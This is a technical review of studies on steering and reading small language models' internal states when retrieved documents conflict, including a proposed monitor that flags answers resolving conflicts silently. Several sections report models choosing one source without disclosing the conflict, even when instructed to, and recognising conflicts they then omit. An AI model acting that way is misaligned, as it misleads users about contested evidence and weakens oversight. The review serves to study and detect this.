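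The low switching rate is hard to interpret because Assefa and Cho don't define the unit of Gemma's steering strength, 0.05. If 0.05 multiplies the RMS, as in Qwen, it is one-sixtieth of Qwen's strongest setting, and 28 switches would be surprisingly many. If it is a fraction of the state's length, the push is 5% of that length, about half the size of Qwen's, and Gemma is much harder to steer.

In earlier runs of the experiment, the code that intercepts Gemma's states could change the response even when it added nothing to them. Assefa and Cho exclude those runs and report only the results from the corrected code. Researchers doing similar work can easily catch this problem by running the code with a strength of zero and confirming that every response stays identical.

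### Measuring what a neuron adds

Assefa and Cho also ask which parts of the model produce the projection, looking mainly at the MLP neurons. Each neuron $j$ has an activation $z_j$, which depends on the input, and an output vector $o_j$, which is fixed after training. The neuron adds $z_j o_j$ to the residual stream, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons.

To find neurons that are related to source choice, they use a score called CETT, which they adapted from a measure of how sparse a layer's activity is. It compares the length of one neuron's contribution with the length of the whole MLP output:

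$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{|z_j| \, \lVert o_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k z_k o_k \rVert + 10^{-10}}$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. For example, suppose an MLP has two neurons. Neuron A has activation 2 and output vector $(3, 0)$, so it adds $(6, 0)$. Neuron B has activation 1 and output vector $(0, 8)$, so it adds $(0, 8)$. Their sum is $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, and the scores are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B.

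CETT measures the size of a contribution but ignores its direction. The *write projection* measures how far the neuron moves the state along the source-choice direction:

$$m_j = z_j \, (o_j \cdot \hat{v})$$

If $\hat{v}$ is $(1, 0)$ in the example, the write projection is 6 for neuron A and 0 for neuron B. B contributes more to the stream but doesn't affect the readout.

### The neurons that write to the direction

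Qwen has 3,584 MLP neurons in each of its 24 layers, or about 86,000 altogether. Assefa and Cho averaged each neuron's CETT score over the decision tokens and trained a classifier that predicts source choice from a small number of neurons. They repeated this on five splits of the data and kept the neurons that the classifier selected consistently. In Qwen this left about 156 neurons, less than 0.2% of the total.

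They then summed the write projections of the selected neurons and tested whether this sum separates answers from the two documents:

| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | About 156 | 56 |
| Layers with most of them | 11–14 | 6–12 |
| Test rows | 592 | 240 |
| AUROC of summed write projection | 0.934 | 0.974 |
| Correlation with the full projection | 0.755 | 0.794 |
| Average AUROC of random neuron sets | 0.536 | 0.546 |

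Each random set has the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set. In Qwen, 2 of the 100 random sets matched or exceeded the selected neurons' AUROC of 0.934. None matched the selected neurons' difference of 0.0365 between the average write projections for the two documents, so a random set can rank the answers well while moving the state only slightly.

The neurons in layers 13 and 14, which are among the 156, cannot contribute to this result because the direction applies to the state entering layer 13. Among the earlier layers, Assefa and Cho found high AUROCs for layer 3 (0.923), layer 7 (0.872), layer 11 (0.761) and layer 12 (0.827). The high AUROC for layer 3 is surprising because most of the selected neurons are in much later layers.

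The model's architecture may explain this. According to the model card, every fourth layer in Qwen uses full attention, and the rest use Gated DeltaNet. If the count starts from 0, as is common in code, layers 3, 7 and 11 are the only full-attention layers before layer 13. The MLPs in these layers act right after full attention gives each token direct access to earlier tokens, including those in the documents. The match may be a coincidence, which would be easy to check by comparing the same layers in other models with this design.

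The test questions also overlap with those used to select the neurons. Assefa and Cho used 1,350 of FaithEval's 1,500 questions for the selection, so at least 190 of the 340 test questions must have been among them. The overlap can't have affected the direction, which comes from separate training questions, but it could make the selected neurons look somewhat better. The random sets don't correct for this, because their selection used no labels.

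### Do the neurons affect the answer?

The write projections show where part of the readout comes from, but they don't show that the neurons influence Qwen's choice, because the projections too come from the decision tokens.

A more direct test is to change the neurons and see whether the answer changes. Assefa and Cho report that subtracting or rescaling a direction based on the selected neurons left Qwen's behaviour close to the baseline. Other parts of the model may compensate because the neurons are only one of several routes to the same answer, or the neurons may mostly reflect a choice made elsewhere in the model. Assefa and Cho therefore use the neurons to locate the signal and the full source-choice direction to steer the model.

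Attention head 3 in layer 11 (L11H3) may help bring source information to these neurons. In the experiment on swapped documents, copying this head's output from one run into another recovered 65% of the difference in neuron signal between the two runs. For example, if the signal were 5 in the run that supplied the output and −1 in the run that received it, a 65% recovery would raise the −1 to 2.9.

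This result is preliminary. Choosing the best of several heads tends to overstate that head's effect, so it should be tested again on new pairs. Recovery here also refers only to the neuron signal, and copying the head's output might restore most of that signal without making the model answer from the other document.

### Earlier work on steering between context and memory

Researchers had already steered models between using a supplied document and using their memory. These experiments offer other ways to intervene, though they don't distinguish between two documents. Later work has also changed how their results should be interpreted.

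Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained a direction for its influence on the answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, and told it either to use the statement or to ignore it. For each question, they ran both versions and exchanged one component of the last prompt token's state:

$$\tilde{h}_a = h_a - (h_a \cdot u)\,u + (h_b \cdot u)\,u$$

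Here $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the states from the two runs, and $u$ is a direction of length one. They adjusted $u$ until this exchange, which left the rest of the state unchanged, made the model give the answer from the other run.

The experimenters could then remove the instruction and control the model by setting the component to a fixed value, 6 for context or −6 for memory. A model fine-tuned for the task gave the right answer in both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when given written instructions. The same direction worked in the version without this fine-tuning, where the figure was 73%. It failed completely in the base model when the prompt contained no examples, which Minder and colleagues attribute to the base model not being trained to follow instructions.

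Adding to a component shifts it from its starting value, while setting it replaces that value. If two states have projections of −4 and 2, adding 3 gives −1 and 5, while setting them to 6 gives 6 in both cases. Assefa and Cho add to the component, so a state that starts far on one side may stay there. This could explain some of the answers that didn't switch.

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* introduced SpARE, which edits smaller parts of the state. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. SpARE finds the features most closely related to the choice between context and memory. At the last prompt token, it removes the features linked to the unwanted source and adds those linked to the desired one.

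On the NQSwap questions, the method worked better than plain additive steering in Llama3-8B:

| Correct answers from the intended source | No steering | Additive steering | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards memory | 26.6% | 37.9% | 47.5% |
| Steering towards context | 42.7% | 51.9% | 77.7% |

Adding features without removing any gave worse results than no steering. Assefa and Cho succeeded with a simple addition, but their direction is a difference between two averages, so adding it also moves the state away from what is typical of Document 1. Yang and colleagues' neutral-centre steering also adds a difference between averages.

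### When the same component changes its role

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports that an attention head's effect in Gemma-2b can reverse when the conflict takes a different form. The results from 2024 might suggest that a model has fixed parts for using context and memory, but this finding makes that harder to assume.

They first used short conflicts, in which one sentence gives the wrong capital of a country. They identified the four attention heads whose removal most increased the probability of the answer in the text, by 0.11 to 0.18. They then used longer passages that supported the same kind of false claim with coherent evidence. Removing two of the four heads still increased the probability of the answer in the text, but removing either of the others reduced it, by 0.17 and 0.13.

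Interventions that worked individually could also interfere with each other. With the longer passages, the probability of the answer from memory was 0.03 before Li and colleagues removed any heads. It rose to 0.12 when they removed the most helpful head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but was only 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Removing a head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

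The JuICE method deals with this by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads that have a consistent effect across different kinds of conflict. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs, so the size and direction of each change no longer depend on the other changes. With the longer passages, JuICE raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy when answering from memory from 0.2% to 73.4%. A version that made the changes in a single run reached 52.7%.

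The model's behaviour can be just as sensitive to the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* found that rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Adding about 128 tokens of unrelated text between the false statement and the question made Pythia-2.8B answer from context 93% of the time, up from 29%. Unrelated text often had the opposite effect in other model families.

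A single direction may still work across prompts, since different heads could write to the same direction on different inputs, and Minder and colleagues' direction did transfer to other datasets. But Assefa and Cho selected their neurons and steered the model using one prompt format and one kind of document pair. When the documents are longer or the conflict takes several steps to find, the same neurons may do something else, and steering by the same amount may have a different effect.

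### From influence to the model's usual route

The Qwen experiment gives strong evidence that changing the state along the source-choice direction can change which document the answer follows, at least within the tested window. This doesn't show that Qwen normally chooses a document this way. The change can create a state that the model would never reach by itself, and the later layers might respond to that state in a way that has little to do with the usual choice.

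The exchange that Minder and colleagues used would be a better test because it uses only values that occur naturally. Suppose Qwen answers 1985 in both document orders, so that it follows Document 2 in the original order and Document 1 after the swap. A researcher could prefill "Ireland gained independence in" in both runs and copy the projection onto $\hat{v}$ from the swapped run into the original one, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If Qwen uses the direction to select a document by position, it should now follow Document 1 and answer 1922. The copied projection couldn't have carried over that answer from the swapped run, because Qwen answered 1985 in both runs.

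To test whether information about which document to use reaches the output only through this direction, the researcher could instead set the projection to the midpoint between the two groups in every run. If Qwen then chose between the documents almost at random, that would show that its choice depends heavily on the direction. If it mostly kept its original answers, the information must also reach the output some other way.

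The choice of document seems likely to influence the answer by other routes too. More than half of the answers from Document 1 did not switch to Document 2 under the strongest steering, though stronger steering might have switched some of them. The logit-lens results also suggest that Qwen begins to favour one answer well before layer 13. The direction may carry a preference formed in earlier layers, and steering can change the answer by overriding that preference before the model writes its answer.

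## Reading and changing whether the model discloses the conflict

Steering along the source-choice direction can change an answer from 1985 to 1922, but it doesn't make the model tell the reader that the documents disagree. Even models much larger than Qwen3.5-0.8B often don't mention such conflicts.

### How often models mention a conflict

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted contradictions in collections of news articles by having sentences in two articles name different people for the same role. For example, one might call John Delcroft the original lead vocalist of the band Cinderfax, and the other John Ashwren. The band is invented, so models couldn't answer from memory. Most collections mixed two of five languages (Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish). The researchers asked 12 models who held the role,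 with 2,400 queries per model at each collection size.

In the shortest collections, of about 1,000 words, the models gave both names in 85 of 28,800 answers (0.3%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never did. In collections of about 25,000 words, the total fell to 27. Nearly all the other answers gave one name, although some of the smaller models often found neither in the longer collections.

The prompt partly explains this, because it told the model to answer with only the full name. Östling and Kurfalı removed that line in a smaller experiment that also included single-language collections. GPT-5.2 then gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers on the shortest collections, compared with 2 with the line included. The smaller GPT-5-nano gave both in 367 answers on the shortest collections, but in only 12 on long ones. The reasoning models also ran at their lowest effort setting, and more reasoning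 might have exposed more conflicts.

When the models gave one name without mentioning the conflict, swapping the languages of the two sentences usually didn't change which name they gave. When language did decide the answer, the models tended not to use the Russian sentence, and a user who sees only one name can't tell that this happened.

Giving a model room to explain its answer doesn't guarantee that it will disclose the conflict either. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models documents that contradicted facts the models knew, and asked for a short justification with each answer. Only about a third of the justifications flagged the conflict. Google's Gemini and two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the justification. On more realistic writing tasks, the share of responses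 that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. These are context-memory conflicts, so models may sometimes have failed to flag them because the document was persuasive. That explanation is less likely to apply when two documents in the same prompt contradict each other.

Agents that act through software may write no explanation. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, models resolved the conflict by calling a tool in 887 runs, and in 876 of those they wrote nothing besides the call. They described the conflict in 5.1% of all 1,383 runs and stopped to ask the user in 5.9%.

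### Recognising a conflict without mentioning it

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) compares what models acknowledge when asked directly with what they mention while doing a task. The conflicts are between personas, not documents. For example, a prompt might assign the model the roles of both a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest, without giving either priority.

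When asked whether both personas could be satisfied, the five models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of responses. In ordinary tasks with both personas, they stated it in only 22%. They mentioned some tension in another 36% and acknowledged nothing in the remaining 42%.

The two rates aren't perfectly comparable. Each of the eight persona pairs had only one direct question, and a question about compatibility may prompt a model to look for a problem. Some of the tasks may also have had answers that suited both personas. But Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the conflict in nearly every direct check and rarely while answering, so an inability to recognise the conflict can't alone explain why it usually didn't mention it.

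Assefa and Cho report no comparable check for Qwen. A model with 0.8 billion parameters may leave out a conflict because it never compared the two documents. Asking it directly whether the documents give the same date would help to distinguish this from detecting the conflict but not reporting it.

### When a one-sided answer is a failure

Whether a one-sided answer counts as a failure depends partly on the instructions. The base prompt in the source-choice experiments instructs Qwen to resolve conflicts with known facts rather than report disagreement between the documents. If Qwen replies "1985" under this prompt, it has still chosen one document without disclosing the conflict, but it hasn't clearly failed to follow instructions.

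The disclosure prompt is less ambiguous, since it tells the model to notify the user of any conflict or mismatch in the documents. A one-sided answer to that prompt is a failure to do what the user asked. Assefa and Cho ran it on 1,500 questions and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, the model that also checked Gemma's source labels, assign each response one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Qwen | Gemma |
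|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decided | Chooses one document without really disclosing the conflict | 707 | 1,149 |
| Conflict-aware leaning | Discloses the conflict but still favours one document | 193 | 74 |
| Conflict-aware unresolved | Discloses the conflict and takes no side | 336 | 71 |
| Weak | Low-quality, evasive or not clearly aware of the conflict | 83 | 203 |
| Truncated | Too incomplete to judge | 181 | 3 |

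*Broad disclosure* counts answers with either conflict-aware label, while *strict disclosure* counts only unresolved answers. Qwen's broad rate is 35.3% (529 of 1,500 responses), and its strict rate is 22.4% (336). Both rates count truncated responses as non-disclosures. Excluding those responses would raise the broad rate to about 40%. Gemma's broad rate is 9.7%.

The prompt probably helps Qwen considerably. In the earlier audit of 1,443 baseline answers, the judge labelled 10.9% conflict-aware, and only eight answers disclosed the conflict without taking a side. But the two sets of answers are not matched, so the difference between 10.9% and 35.3% doesn't measure the prompt's effect exactly.

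### How reliable the labels are

The judge saw the question, each document's accepted answers and the response. Assefa and Cho checked samples of its labels by hand but did not run a blinded study that measured agreement between annotators. In the Gemma data, they changed five labels from leaning to unresolved because, according to the judge's explanations, the responses chose neither side. These five are a small share of the 1,500 labels but make up 7% of Gemma's unresolved answers.

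The boundary between plain and leaning answers is more of a concern, because the manual review found noisy labels there and the broad disclosure rate depends largely on this boundary. For example, "It was 1985, although another date appears" could be labeled plain or leaning, depending on whether the judge counts the second clause as a disclosure. Three judge models all agreed on only five of 13 other borderline responses.

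Other studies also give reason for caution about judges' labels. Lee, Kum and colleagues compared five judges, whose average Cohen's kappa was 0.72 on whether a response declared a conflict, but they still found the acknowledgement labels sensitive to the choice of judge. Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models rate how dangerous responses were, and the kappa between these judges and human annotators ranged from only 0.12 to 0.38. Gemini may do much better at the simpler task of judging whether an answer mentions a conflict. Human labels for a few hundred answers near the plain–leaning boundary would show how much the 35.3% might change.

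### Reading disclosure before the response

Assefa and Cho calculate disclosure directions in the same way as the source-choice direction, by subtracting one group's average state from another's. All the rows use the disclosure prompt, so a difference in instructions can't separate the groups. The best readouts came from layer 17 at the last token before the response:

| Model | Answers compared with plain answers | Test AUROC |
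|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Leaning and unresolved (broad) | 0.767 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Unresolved only (strict) | 0.855 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Leaning and unresolved (broad) | 0.820 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Unresolved only (strict) | 0.907 |

Qwen's broad readout ranks about 23% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with less than 1% for source choice. But the source-choice readout uses states from the answer itself, while the disclosure readout predicts what the model will write. The disclosure readout is therefore better evidence of a state that precedes the behaviour, despite its lower score.

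A readout of whether the model will disclose the conflict might provide no more information than the model's output probabilities, as with an early readout of source choice. If disclosures often begin with "The documents" and plain answers with the subject of the question, the readout may partly reflect which opening the model is about to write. Comparing the readout with the probabilities of common openings would test this.

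Gemma's higher scores are also based on few examples. If its 71 unresolved answers are spread evenly across the data, only about 14 of them are in the 240 test rows. The standard error of the 0.907 score would then be about 0.05, so the data do not establish that disclosure is easier to read in Gemma than in Qwen.

Breaking the broad group down gives a clearer idea of what the Qwen direction measures. The layer-17 direction separates unresolved answers from plain ones with an AUROC of 0.854, but leaning answers from plain ones with only 0.615. Unresolved answers make up about 63.5% of Qwen's conflict-aware answers, and the AUROC for a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts:

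$$0.635 \times 0.854 + 0.365 \times 0.615 \approx 0.767$$

This matches the broad score, so both figures probably describe the broad direction. Leaning and unresolved answers both disclose the conflict, so a direction that mainly tracked disclosure should easily separate both from plain answers. The much lower score for leaning answers suggests that the direction mostly tracks whether the model will avoid taking a side.

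### Whether source choice and disclosure are separate states

Assefa and Cho conclude that source choice and disclosure seem to be different internal states rather than the same computation under two labels. In Qwen, source choice is easiest to read at layer 13 during the answer, and disclosure at layer 17 before the response. Gemma shows a similar pattern at layers 12 and 17. The behaviours also differ, since a model can follow Document 2 with or without mentioning Document 1.

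This makes it unlikely that the two readouts are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the states are independent. The directions come from different prompts, and the best layer and token may differ between labels even if the underlying information overlaps. The labels also overlap, because an unresolved answer by definition follows neither document.

A single quantity could determine both which document the model uses and whether it discloses the conflict. In the earlier toy example, the midpoint between the two documents' average projections was 1.1. Suppose the model wrote an unresolved answer whenever its preference was close to 1.1, and otherwise answered from the document on whichever side of 1.1 the preference fell. A direction fitted to separate Document 1 from Document 2 would miss this pattern, because unresolved answers would lie between the two groups. A second direction fitted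 to disclosure might then seem to measure a separate quantity while tracking something that accompanies a weak preference.

Assefa and Cho report neither the angle between the two directions nor any experiment that steers one behaviour and measures the other. Several tests could fill the gap:

- Fit both directions on the same prompt, layer and token, then calculate the cosine of the angle between them. In Qwen's 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.5 would indicate substantial overlap.
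- Check whether answers near the source-choice midpoint disclose the conflict more often. If they do, strength of preference and disclosure are related even if the directions are perpendicular.
- Compare leaning answers with plain answers that follow the same document. Both groups take the same side, so a readout that separated them would have to track disclosure itself. The AUROC of 0.615 suggests that the current direction would do poorly.
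- Steer source choice under the disclosure prompt and count disclosures, then steer disclosure and count which document the leaning answers favour. If the states are separate, each push should mainly change its own behaviour.

The last test matters most for anyone who wants to change disclosure without changing the answer. At the strongest source-choice settings, some of Qwen's answers no longer had a clear source. Checking whether those answers disclosed the conflict would be an easy first step.

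### Steering answers that ignored the instruction

The steering experiment starts from 141 held-out rows where Qwen gave a plain answer despite the instruction to report conflicts. Assefa and Cho focus on the 109 rows where Qwen's closed-book answer matched neither document. Of the other 32 rows, 23 had a closed-book answer that matched the original answer, seven had an ambiguous one and two had no matching closed-book record. The disclosure rate on the 109 rows is zero without steering because Assefa and Cho selected only rows where Qwen had not disclosed the conflict.

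In one example, the question is when the first Pokémon game came out. Document 1 gives 1996 and Document 2 gives 1989. With the disclosure prompt alone, Qwen answered 1989 and didn't mention the conflict. With steering, it reported both dates and concluded that it couldn't tell from the context which was right. This response is more transparent, but the user still doesn't learn that 1996 is correct.

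The push uses the same formula as for source choice, but it applies at layer 17 to the last prompt token and the first 12 response tokens. A strength of 6 adds a vector about 19% as long as the state, and a strength of 8 adds one about 25% as long, compared with 9.4% at the strongest source-choice setting.

| Steering | Disclosures among 109 answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0 | 0% |
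| Layer 17 at +6 | 20 | 18% |
| Layer 17 at +8 | 29 | 27% |
| Layer 17 at +10 and layer 23 at +12 | 46 | 42% |

The last setting adds a second direction, which Assefa and Cho call *anti-collapse*. A response can say that the documents disagree and then end with "so the answer is 1989". To discourage this, they computed the direction as the difference between the average state before noncommittal answers and the average state before answers that effectively chose a side. At layer 23, this direction had a test AUROC of 0.808.

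Of the 46 disclosures with both directions, 27 took no side and 19 leaned towards one document. Another 56 answers remained one-sided, and the other seven were presumably weak or truncated. On all 141 rows, the same setting produced 58 disclosures (41%), so the closed-book restriction hardly affects the result.

The combined setting also raises the strength at layer 17 from 8 to 10, so it is unclear how much the anti-collapse direction contributes. The first direction alone might have produced more than 29 disclosures at that strength. Assefa and Cho also call the combined setting the best one. If they chose it by comparing results on these same rows, its 42% is probably somewhat too high. A fair comparison would use new questions and run each direction alone at the strengths used in the combination.

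Random pushes are an especially important control here because every answer starts as a non-disclosure, so any disruption can only keep the rate at zero or raise it. Assefa and Cho describe the same kind of random control as for source choice, but they give no disclosure counts for it in the text. The increase from 20 to 29 as the push grows is consistent with a real effect of the direction, though a larger random push might also disrupt more answers.

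The experiment also leaves out prompts whose documents agree. Steering that makes Qwen write "the documents conflict" might make it claim a conflict where none exists, particularly at these strengths. Running the same steering on agreeing documents would measure that risk. Steering answers that already disclosed the conflict would also help, because a system that steered every response might make some of those answers worse.

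More disclosure doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yu and colleagues gave models retrieved documents, some of them misleading, over a four-turn conversation. The third turn asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and the fourth asked for a recommendation. Telling the models that they could express uncertainty had opposite effects on safety in two of them:

| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Dangerous recommendations |
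|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 87% | 67% → 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% → 92% | 39% → 47% |

The danger rates come from one of the unreliable judges and are probably too high, but human labels also showed a reduction for Qwen2.5-7B. The acknowledgement rates come from keyword matching, and the word "however" alone accounted for much of the baseline rate. Even so, the Llama result is a reason for caution about the 19 leaning answers in the steering experiment, which tell the user about the conflict but may still favour the wrong document.

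## Using the readout as a monitor

Steering tries to change what the model writes. A monitor leaves the response alone and marks the answers that a reader should treat with caution. Assefa and Cho propose this for retrieval systems: if the documents disagree, the source signal is strong and the response doesn't disclose the disagreement, the system should treat the answer as contested evidence that the model settled silently. They give no cutoffs and don't say how a deployed system would find out that the documents disagree, so a working rule needs some additions. One version is

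$$\text{flag if} \quad c \ge \tau_c, \quad |s - m| \ge \tau_s \quad \text{and the response does not disclose the conflict}$$

Here $c$ is the score from a conflict detector, $s$ is the answer's projection onto the source-choice direction, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. The builder chooses the cutoffs $\tau_c$ and $\tau_s$. In the earlier toy example, the midpoint was 1.1 and each group's average was 2.5 away from it. With $\tau_s = 1.5$, an answer with a projection of 3.6 would count as strongly committed. An answer at 2.2 would not, even though it is on Document 2's side of the midpoint.

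### Where each signal comes from

| Signal | Obtained from | Available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A comparison of the documents, or a probe on the prompt's states | Before the answer | Misses conflicts that take several steps to see, or reports one between pages about different people |
| Source choice | The projection at the decision tokens | While the model writes the answer | Reads the wrong tokens, or is strong when the documents agree |
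| Disclosure | The text of the response | After the response | Misreads a vague hedge |

Assefa and Cho's experiments on source choice didn't need a conflict detector, because every pair of documents in them conflicts. A deployed system does need one, and the source readout can't take its place. The readout was trained only on conflicting pairs, so its training didn't determine where an answer should project when both documents give 1922. The projection might fall near the midpoint, or far to one side because the model relied more on one document, which would look like a commitment even though there was no conflict to disclose. The agreement controls suggest that a related neuron signal is weaker without a conflict, but they don't give a false-alarm rate.

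For disclosure, the finished text is a better source than the activations. The readout taken before the response makes many errors, and the system will have the full response a moment later. The system should check the whole response, since a model may give one date first and mention the other date two sentences later.

The source readout therefore adds less than the proposal suggests. Once a system has established that the documents conflict and that the response gives an answer without mentioning the conflict, the answer almost certainly follows one of them. The exceptions are answers that follow neither document, such as a date from the model's memory. The readout can still show which document the answer follows, which would make a warning more useful. It might also catch some of the conflict detector's mistakes.

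### How often a flag would be correct

An illustrative example shows why those mistakes matter. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, of which 100 have conflicting documents, and the model answers 47 of those silently. That is the rate at which Qwen gave plain one-sided answers under the disclosure prompt. Suppose also that the conflict detector finds 90% of conflicts and wrongly reports one for 5% of the other questions. Disclosure detection is perfect, and for now every answer has a strong source signal. Then

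$$\text{true flags} = 0.90 \times 47 \approx 42 \qquad \text{false flags} = 0.05 \times 900 = 45$$

and the *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is $42/(42 + 45)$, or about 48%. The disclosure check can't remove any of the 45 false flags, because a response has no conflict to disclose when the documents agree.

Precision falls quickly as conflicts become rarer:

| Questions with conflicts | Silent answers | True flags | False flags | Precision |
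|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 118 | 106 | 38 | 74% |
| 100 | 47 | 42 | 45 | 48% |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 49 | 15% |

The rate in the first row is close to the one Liu, Ning and colleagues found in Google results for factual questions. An organisation's own files, where someone removes outdated versions, might be closer to the last row.

Reducing false alarms would improve precision far more than finding more of the conflicts. With 100 conflicts, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision from 48% to about 82%, while finding every conflict would raise it only to 51%. However, confirming a 1% rate takes a lot of data. A detector that raised no false alarms on 100 questions without conflicts could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 3%.

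The source readout could also raise precision, but only if it were strong more often for true flags than for false ones. If $a$ is the share of true flags that pass its cutoff and $b$ is the share of false flags that pass, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{42a}{42a + 45b}$$

If the readout passes true and false flags at the same rate ($a = b$), precision stays at 48% and the extra condition only loses true flags. If it passed 95% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones, precision would rise to about 75%. To reach 80% precision without losing any true flags, it could pass at most 23% of the false ones.

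Nobody can calculate $b$ from the published results. To estimate it, a researcher could run the readout on answers based on documents that agree and count how many projections are strong. The best test cases would be the detector's false alarms, since pages it wrongly flags as contradictory may also produce unusual projections. Assefa and Cho report no test of the complete rule in their two small models or in a larger or deployed one. They describe the directions as diagnostic rather than ready for deployment.

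### Tools that read only the text

Several other tools could do some or all of the monitor's work:

| Tool | What it measures | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Which documents contain the answer's wording | Text | Almost none |
| Language model judge | Conflict, source and disclosure, depending on its prompt | Text | One model call |
| ConflictScore | Whether some documents support a claim and others contradict it | Text | A check of each claim against each document |
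| Removing documents | How far the answer's probability depends on each document | Output probabilities | About one run per document |
| Decomposing activations | How much each input token contributes to a projection | Weights and activations | One larger run |
| Source-choice readout | Which document's answers the current state resembles | Activations | One dot product per token |

Text matching is the obvious first choice for short answers. If "1985" appears only in Document 2, the source is clear. Text matching has no general accuracy figure, but Assefa and Cho's exact matching could not resolve about a quarter of the answers in swapped order, even with alias lists that a deployed system would lack.

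A language model judge can handle paraphrases. Assefa and Cho already have Gemini judge whether the conflict is real, which document the response follows and whether it discloses the disagreement. Those three outputs are enough to apply the whole rule without activations. But Assefa and Cho didn't measure Gemini's accuracy against independent human labels, and GPT-4o-mini missed about one in six of the harder conflicts in MAGIC.

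Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, break the judge's task into smaller steps. A language model splits the response into separate claims, then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The tool reports the share of such claims, along with an average of

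$$\frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{contradicting documents}}$$

The bare answer "1985" scores 1/2 on this ratio in the Irish example. If a third page also gave 1922, "1985" would score 2/3 and "1922" would score 1/3, so the ratio is higher when a larger share of the pages contradicts the chosen source.

To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 examples from existing datasets, 1,280 of them with conflicts. Gemini-3.5-Flash flagged 90.1% of the examples with conflicts and 2.3% of those without, so 98.0% of its flags were correct. The true figures may be slightly better, since 28 of 50 errors that the researchers checked by hand came from faulty labels in the datasets. In the illustrative example, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% would leave about 21 false flags and raise precision to 67%. These figures assume that each answer makes a single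 claim. If a response made five claims and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 11%.

Processing all 2,293 examples took about six hours with Claude Haiku 4.5, or 9.7 seconds each. That is acceptable for an audit but slow for a chat interface.

ConflictScore can also penalise a response for disclosing a conflict. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so both documents support "one document gives 1922 and the other gives 1985". But if the splitting step turns this sentence into two claims, each document may seem to contradict one of them. They suspect that this affected their test on reports about controversial topics. In that test, detailed instructions to hedge and attribute statements lowered the share of conflicting claims only from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4-Mini, and raised it from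 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B.

They also showed the model the conflicts that ConflictScore had found after it answered a multiple-choice question, then asked it to answer again. Among the flagged questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed 2.9% of its 171 right ones to wrong ones. The experiment measured correctness, not disclosure, but it suggests that asking the model to answer again can be a reasonable response to a flag even when many flagged answers were already right.

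### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Tools that compare texts can show that Document 2 supports "1985", but not that the model used Document 2. *Context attribution* addresses this by measuring how the answer depends on each part of the prompt. The simplest method removes one document at a time and calculates

$$r_i = \log P(y \mid \text{all documents}) - \log P(y \mid \text{all documents except } i)$$

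for the answer $y$. Suppose the model gives "1985" a probability of 0.6 with both documents and 0.01 without Document 2. Then $r_2 = \log 60$, or about 4.1, which points clearly to Document 2. Now suppose another model learned 1922 in training and gives that answer with a probability of 0.6. If removing Document 1 lowers the probability only to 0.5, then $r_1$ is about 0.18, and Document 1 looks almost irrelevant although it supports the answer.

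Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this problem directly in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They fine-tuned three open models on a set of cybersecurity texts, then gave each question six passages, three from those texts and three the model had never seen. Four attribution methods ranked the passages quite differently after fine-tuning than before, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also converted the methods' scores into labels for whether a passage's content came from the context or from the model's memory. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The conversion may explain part of this failure, since the methods don't produce such labels themselves.

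Overlapping passages cause a similar difficulty. Qwen3-32B kept the full benefit of the context when given only the three passages that one method, TracLLM, ranked highest. It lost only 44% of that benefit when those three were removed, because the remaining passages contained much of the same information. Two web pages that both give 1922 would cause the same problem.

Removing each document in turn would still be a strong baseline for the source-choice readout when two documents conflict. Qwen rarely recalled either FaithEval answer closed-book, so memory should seldom hide the effect of removing a document. Removal also takes only two extra runs, and the model doesn't have to write a new answer in either.

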